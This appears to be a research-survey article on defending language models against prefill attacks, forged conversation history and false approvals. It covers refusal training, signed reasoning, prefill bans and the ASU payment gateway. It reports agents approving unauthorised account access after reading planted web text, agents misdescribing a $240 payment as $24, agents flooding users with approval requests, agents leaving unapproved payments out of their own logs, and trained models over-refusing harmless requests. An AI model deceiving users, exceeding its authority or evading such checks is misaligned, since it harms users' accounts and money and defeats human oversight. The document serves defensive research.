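The successful version trains the model's predictions throughout the planted opening:

loss = average over t of KL(p₀, q_t)

Here p₀ is the original model's prediction for the first token of its answer when nothing has been planted, and q_t is the new model's prediction at position t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. At every position in the planted text, the new model learns to predict the token the original model would have started its answer with. For a harmful request, that token usually starts a refusal, so the training closely resembles recovery training.

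This reduced the rate to zero in both models, from 52% in Llama and 36% in Gemma. The rate is the share of harmful requests a model complies with after a prefill, minus the share it complies with without one. There were only 50 test cases, so a true rate of a few percent is possible. Llama's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 59.4% to 58.6%. Gautam and colleagues also added some ordinary examples of refusals to the training, so consistency may not account for the whole drop.

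### More than one way to refuse

Many models' refusals depend heavily on a single direction in their activations, and removing it makes them answer almost anything. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such a model fail-open, because it complies when one part fails. They train models to fail closed, which means the models still refuse when a part fails. Their method finds the direction on which refusal depends, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction and repeats the training with both blocked, continuing for up to ten rounds.

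Blocking all ten directions after training raised Llama3-8B's rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The rate reached 97% in a version trained with just one direction blocked at a time.

The training used no prefills. After it, Coalson and Hong tested five models with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens and found that the average rate of harmful answers had fallen from 49.6% to 21.7%. The average is misleading because three of the models were at or below 5.5%, while Llama3-8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. Yet Llama3-8B had been the most resistant to attacks through the user's message, giving harmful answers only 0.5% of the time. Spare refusal mechanisms apparently do little for that model once an answer has begun, and Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may need training on prefills as well.

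General accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every model, but two of the five models complied 24 and 26 points less often with harmless requests that sound dangerous. The tests did not include models that reason before answering.

### What the models learn

None of these methods teaches a model to recognise who wrote a passage. Recovery training and fail-closed alignment teach it to refuse harmful content, and J-Anchor responds to signs of harm in the request. This is an advantage for safety, since a model should also stop a harmful answer that it began itself. Only consistency training aims to make the model ignore the planted text. But when a request is harmful, the model refuses whether it ignores the text or objects to it, so the results can't show which it has learned.

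Testing a trained model with a harmless prefill would help show what it has learned. Suppose a user asks for a drink to go with an afternoon of reading, and the software begins the model's answer with a sentence about coffee. A model that judges content should continue the answer, while one that ignores planted text should start again with its own suggestion, such as tea. A model that refuses has learned to treat an unexpected opening as a reason to refuse. Yang and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only without a prefill, so their figures don't show which of these a model would do.

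*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) plants unsafe reasoning before the model answers harmful requests and overcautious reasoning before it answers harmless ones. It rewards good final answers, so a model that always refuses does poorly. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does the same in half of its training data and also rewards sound reasoning. But all the planted reasoning in both papers is bad, so a model could do well by ignoring it without assessing it. Neither approach requires the model to identify where the reasoning came from.

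Other training methods do try to teach models to track who wrote a text, but they don't work reliably. Training models to report planted answers made most of the models more susceptible to prefills. Instruction hierarchy training helps only when a model correctly identifies the source of the text.

### Harmless falsehoods and real approvals

A defense's success on harmful requests is weak evidence that it would stop a forged recommendation of coffee. J-Anchor would probably not switch on for something so harmless, and the refusal directions that Coalson and Hong trained into Llama3-8B are much less active on harmless requests. A false approval for a kilogram of coffee beans would therefore get past both defenses.

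Some evidence suggests that resistance carries over between harmful and harmless cases. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B not to go along with users' mistaken suggestions, and its prefill rate on another set of harmful requests fell from 52% to 34%. Training it against harmful prompts cut the influence of mistaken suggestions to 42% of its original level. They didn't test whether training on prefills protects a model from harmless false records. Defences are also difficult to compare because, according to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), no shared test measures both how much tampering they catch and how often they raise false alarms.

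Consistency training could be tried directly on harmless preferences, since it needs only a version of the conversation with the planted text and one without. Approvals are harder. If a false approval reads exactly like a real one, the model receives the same text with two different correct responses. Suppose a share q of the approvals in its training data are false. The lowest average loss then comes from

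p(act | approval) = 1 − q

If one approval in ten is false, the model would act 90% of the time, whether the approval is real or false. More training can't improve on this unless the model receives some evidence of where the approval came from.

Most conversation history is genuine, so a model trained to distrust its history in general would often distrust genuine text. When Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 about planted text, it abandoned its own unaltered replies more often. A model that restarted its answer after every prefill would also be useless to developers who use prefills to set the answer's format.

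Ignoring real replies makes sense in some tasks, such as word problems that the user reveals piece by piece. *MAIGO* (2026) trains a model to answer as it would if its earlier replies were missing, even though it can see the whole conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) offers a way to find which replies matter by changing one at a time and replaying the user's messages.

That kind of training works poorly for approvals. Users often grant permission by answering "yes" to the assistant's question, and a model that disregards its own question can't tell what the user agreed to.

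## Checking history and approvals outside the model

Training can't give a model evidence of where an approval came from. Software outside the model can check the source more reliably because it doesn't have to judge from the text. It can keep its own copy of the conversation, sign what the model writes so that later changes can be detected, or ask the user directly and store the answer where the agent can't edit it.

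### Histories kept by the provider

When a developer lets OpenAI store a conversation, an intruder who alters the developer's database doesn't change what the model reads. The developer can also retrieve a stored response and compare it with a transcript that looks wrong. OpenAI keeps single responses for 30 days by default but doesn't apply that limit to stored conversations.

Storing a message doesn't verify it, though. Developers can add up to 20 items at a time to a stored conversation, including messages labeled as the assistant's, which OpenAI describes only as "presumed to have been generated by the model". The system message can also change, because earlier instructions don't carry over when a developer continues from a stored response, according to OpenAI's *Compact a response*. A stored history can therefore be accurate word for word and still seem to show a model breaking rules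 it hadn't yet received, as in Menon and colleagues' experiment with the rewritten goal.

### What a signature covers

A digital signature is a code computed from a piece of text and a secret key. If anyone changes the text, the code no longer matches. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, every block of Claude's private reasoning comes with a signature and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Anthropic uses the signature to check that Claude wrote the block. On many models, the readable version is blank by default, and Anthropic's servers ignore any text a developer adds there.

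On its newest models, Anthropic also ties each block to everything before it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, a block fails the check if the system message, the list of tools or any earlier message has changed. Suppose Claude recommends tea and then a biscuit to go with it, and a program later changes "tea" to "coffee" in the first reply. Any reasoning behind the biscuit recommendation then fails the check. But if the program makes the change before the user asks about food, the check doesn't detect the change, because no reasoning follows the altered text yet. A forged turn at the end of the history goes undetected for the same reason. Anthropic accepts replies from other companies' models there as ordinary text. Outside tool use, a developer can also leave out the earlier reasoning.

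These gaps fit the check's purpose. According to a support article, also called *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's output. People could previously make Claude print its encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation before a reasoning block. Developers whose requests fail the check can have Anthropic drop the affected reasoning, and Claude then answers from the edited history. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on some other models, such as Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

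When developers keep the conversation history themselves, it also includes OpenAI's encrypted reasoning. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the model returned encrypted "thought signatures" and rejected some tool-use requests that left them out.

A valid signature proves that the model produced the text and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't prove that the text is true or that it gives anyone permission. If an agent's notes falsely record that the user approved a purchase of coffee beans, Claude may reason that it has approval, and Anthropic will correctly sign that reasoning. Developers who later remove the planted note must also remove all the reasoning after it. This discards some useful work along with any conclusions Claude drew from the note.

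### Prefills after the ban

Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefills, although Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended them even for skipping introductions or keeping a character consistent in role-play.

The ban covers only a final message under the assistant label, which is how Anthropic defines a prefill. If a program adds a user message after it, the same words become an earlier turn, which Claude accepts. Agno, a framework for building agents, now does this automatically, according to its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Claude then starts a new message instead of continuing a half-finished one, so the supplied words no longer fix how its answer begins. But they may be harder to recognise as forged, since the older Claude Opus 4.5 flagged forged turns much less often than planted openings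 in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Anthropic also combines consecutive messages with the same label into one turn, so a forged user message placed next to a real one becomes part of the same turn.

### Second-hand permission

Developers have written rules for approvals that reach a model through another agent or a tool. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, if an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that somebody approved the action, not as the approval itself. Claude should check the report against other information if the action could have serious consequences. It should also treat instructions inside a document or a tool's output as information. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give tool output and quoted text no authority by default, so a model should follow instructions in them only if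 someone with authority has told it to.

A model can be given such a rule and still fail to apply it. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested agents that browse the web while signed in as their user. Text planted on a page led them to approve an outside program's access to the user's account, or to register an address that would receive the account's billing data. Without a defence, the agents did so in all 73 runs. Even when told explicitly that only the user's task could authorise an approval, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, it approved access in only 1 of 10 runs on pages that labelled the outside party and used standard terms for granting access. The instruction may have worked better there because the pages gave the model more clues.

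Hossen also moved the check to the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the service gets a list of what the user's task authorises, such as one named program's access to one named account, and it rejects everything else. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, and the service rejected them all. It also accepted the request in all 73 runs where the task did authorise it.

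The perfect score against attacks is less impressive than it looks, because those tasks authorised nothing and the agents had no other route to the action. In a closer test, the task named one account and a page contained a request for access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the account from the page in all five runs, and the service rejected it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs.

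This strictness can also block legitimate requests. A user who asks an agent to finish the set-up steps in a guide hasn't named any address, so the service would reject even a legitimate one until the user restated the task. The planted text also still affected the agent's final report, which listed approving access as a next step for the user in 49 of the 53 runs where the service had blocked it.

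### A payment for $24

When the task doesn't make clear what the user wants, the software has to ask the user for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it is tied to the exact action the software carries out. European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments, where the customer's authentication code must be tied to the amount and the payee.

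Their system, ASU (Agent Step-Up), meets both conditions with a gateway, a program on a separate machine that all important actions must pass through. Suppose an agent wants to buy a kilogram of coffee beans for $24:

1. The agent asks the gateway to pay the shop $24. The gateway puts the request into a standard form and computes a digest, a short code that is in practice unique to that request.
2. If its policy requires approval, the gateway shows the user a card on their phone. It takes the amount, the payee and every other detail from the request itself, and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted.
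3. If the user approves, the phone signs a code that covers this one payment.
4. The agent comes back with the approval's identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and makes the payment it stored in the first step.

The code that the phone signs is

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g)

H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short code. The tag names the format, h is the digest of the payment, id identifies the approval, n is a random number used once, and g describes any standing permission the user grants at the same time. An unused approval expires.

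Suppose the agent reads something after the approval that leads it to change the amount to $240. The new request has a different digest, so the gateway rejects it. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway pays the original $24, and a second attempt fails because the approval has already been used. If the user had approved only the agent's session, the $240 payment could have gone through.

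The agent might instead ask for $240 from the start and tell the user that it is paying $24. The phone's signature would then be valid for $240. The digest can't prevent this, so the user can catch it only by reading the card.

The user could also tick a box to allow similar payments. The gateway would then accept a set number of payments to the same recipient, each up to a limit. To stop an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones, the default policy requires the user's approval again once the user's actions exceed five, or total more than $200, within ten minutes.

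### How well bound approvals work

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with weaker designs in 27,108 scripted trials. When an approval covered a whole session, an agent succeeded every time it tried to change the action after approval, use the approval twice or apply it to a new recipient. None of these attempts succeeded against ASU.

The card mattered most when the agent lied about what it was doing. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack, with a simulated user who compared the screen with the task. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases when the agent wrote the description and in 3% when the gateway did. In those 3% of cases, the policy allowed the action without asking the user. But the gateway's card was no better than the agent's description when the simulated user believed the agent's explanation wherever it appeared. Removing the explanation cut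 the success rate to 5%.

Some products already let a language model approve requests, so the researchers also tested 15 current models as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. One email had an extra recipient that the agent didn't mention, and all 15 models approved it from the description but refused it from the card. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%.

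No people took part in these tests, so nobody knows how often a real user would notice $240 on the card.

Using a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a card that trusted software showed on the agent's own computer, but none of the experiments involved tampering with that computer. The phone should matter if an attacker controls the computer, or if the user later has to prove what they approved.

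Kodathala and colleagues also have a computer-checked proof that the gateway carries out only what the user approved. It assumes that the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register a phone, and that the page shows the same action the phone signs. The last assumption is needed because the phone's authenticator doesn't display what it signs, so a dishonest page could show $24 while the phone signed for $240.

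Existing software for building agents does worse. The researchers examined ten such frameworks and could test eight approval mechanisms to see whether an action could be changed between approval and execution. Three mechanisms prevented such changes, one partly prevented them and four failed to. Pydantic AI, one of the four, runs the action written in the message history that the calling program supplies, so editing the history changes which action runs when the user approves. By the researchers' reading, none of the frameworks produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. They didn't run their tests on Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

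ASU also can't stop actions that its policy allows. In one scenario, an agent claimed that the user had asked it to write to its memory, and the write succeeded under every design because the policy allowed such writes. A false approval could therefore still get into the agent's notes, but it wouldn't release a payment that needs approval, because the gateway checks for the phone's signature and doesn't read the notes.

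### A record that the agent doesn't write

A firm may have to show that a person approved every payment its agent made. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a claim unless it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The possible verdicts are that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

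Suppose the agent avoids the gateway by paying on the shop's website with a saved card. The records might then look like this:

| Record | Who writes it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | The agent | $24 paid, approved by the user |
| Approval log | The gateway | One approval, for $24 |
| Card statement | The bank | One payment, for $240 |

The claim looks true from the agent's log alone. The records together contradict it if the approval log is complete and the payment was made by the agent rather than by a person with the same card. If the gateway had lost its log for that hour, the missing approval for $240 would not show that the claim was false.

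Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never confirm a claim such as "every payment was approved." If the log shows an approval for every payment, the agent could have produced the same log by also making an unapproved payment and leaving it out. A rule that reads only the log gives the same result in both cases, so it can't safely confirm the claim. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects existing entries but can't reveal missing ones. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and false entries. Protecting a harness's log of its own activity with linked codes exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

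The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent records them, a false approval looks just like a real one, so another system has to keep the record, such as the gateway or a server that issues permissions. The record must also include the details that matter, here the amount and the payee. Zhao's cases are invented, and nobody has tested the method on a real agent. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require many high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

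Police face a similar problem because witnesses' accounts can change, so guidelines advise officers to record a witness's first identification, and how sure the witness was, before anyone comments on it. The record is useful because the witness can't revise it. Like a signature, though, it shows only what the witness said, which can include answers produced by leading questions, as in the Oregon murder case.

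### Interruptions and broken programs

Every approval request interrupts someone, and people who get too many may stop reading them. On 97 harmless tasks, ASU asked for approval 0.75 times per task on average. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated users who grew more likely to approve with each request. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the software never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of that 31% came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking changed with how quickly users were assumed to tire of requests, so a developer can't use these figures to decide how often to ask.

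An agent can also flood the user with requests until they give in. ASU limits how many requests the agent can send, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with a simulated user, because each request it still allows is another chance for a mistake.

Zhao recommends letting people approve a defined batch of actions at once. This reduces interruptions but makes a careless answer more harmful. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' scenarios, an agent tried to extend a permission to a new recipient. When the simulated user was fairly attentive, offering standing permissions lowered the agent's success rate from 20% to zero, because the gateway always ties a permission to a specific recipient. When the user was careless, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%.

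The burden of checks on history falls mostly on developers. Anthropic's check can break programs that summarise their own conversations, insert reminders or change an agent's tools partway through a task. Developers can let Anthropic drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then write many more tokens. Signatures can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes a fault in January 2026 that made Claude reject genuine reasoning when a conversation moved from one cloud platform to another. The ban on prefills has also affected people who never meant to use one. In a forum post, *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained that sessions with Claude 4.6 models ran normally for a while, used up 130 credits and then crashed with the prefill error.
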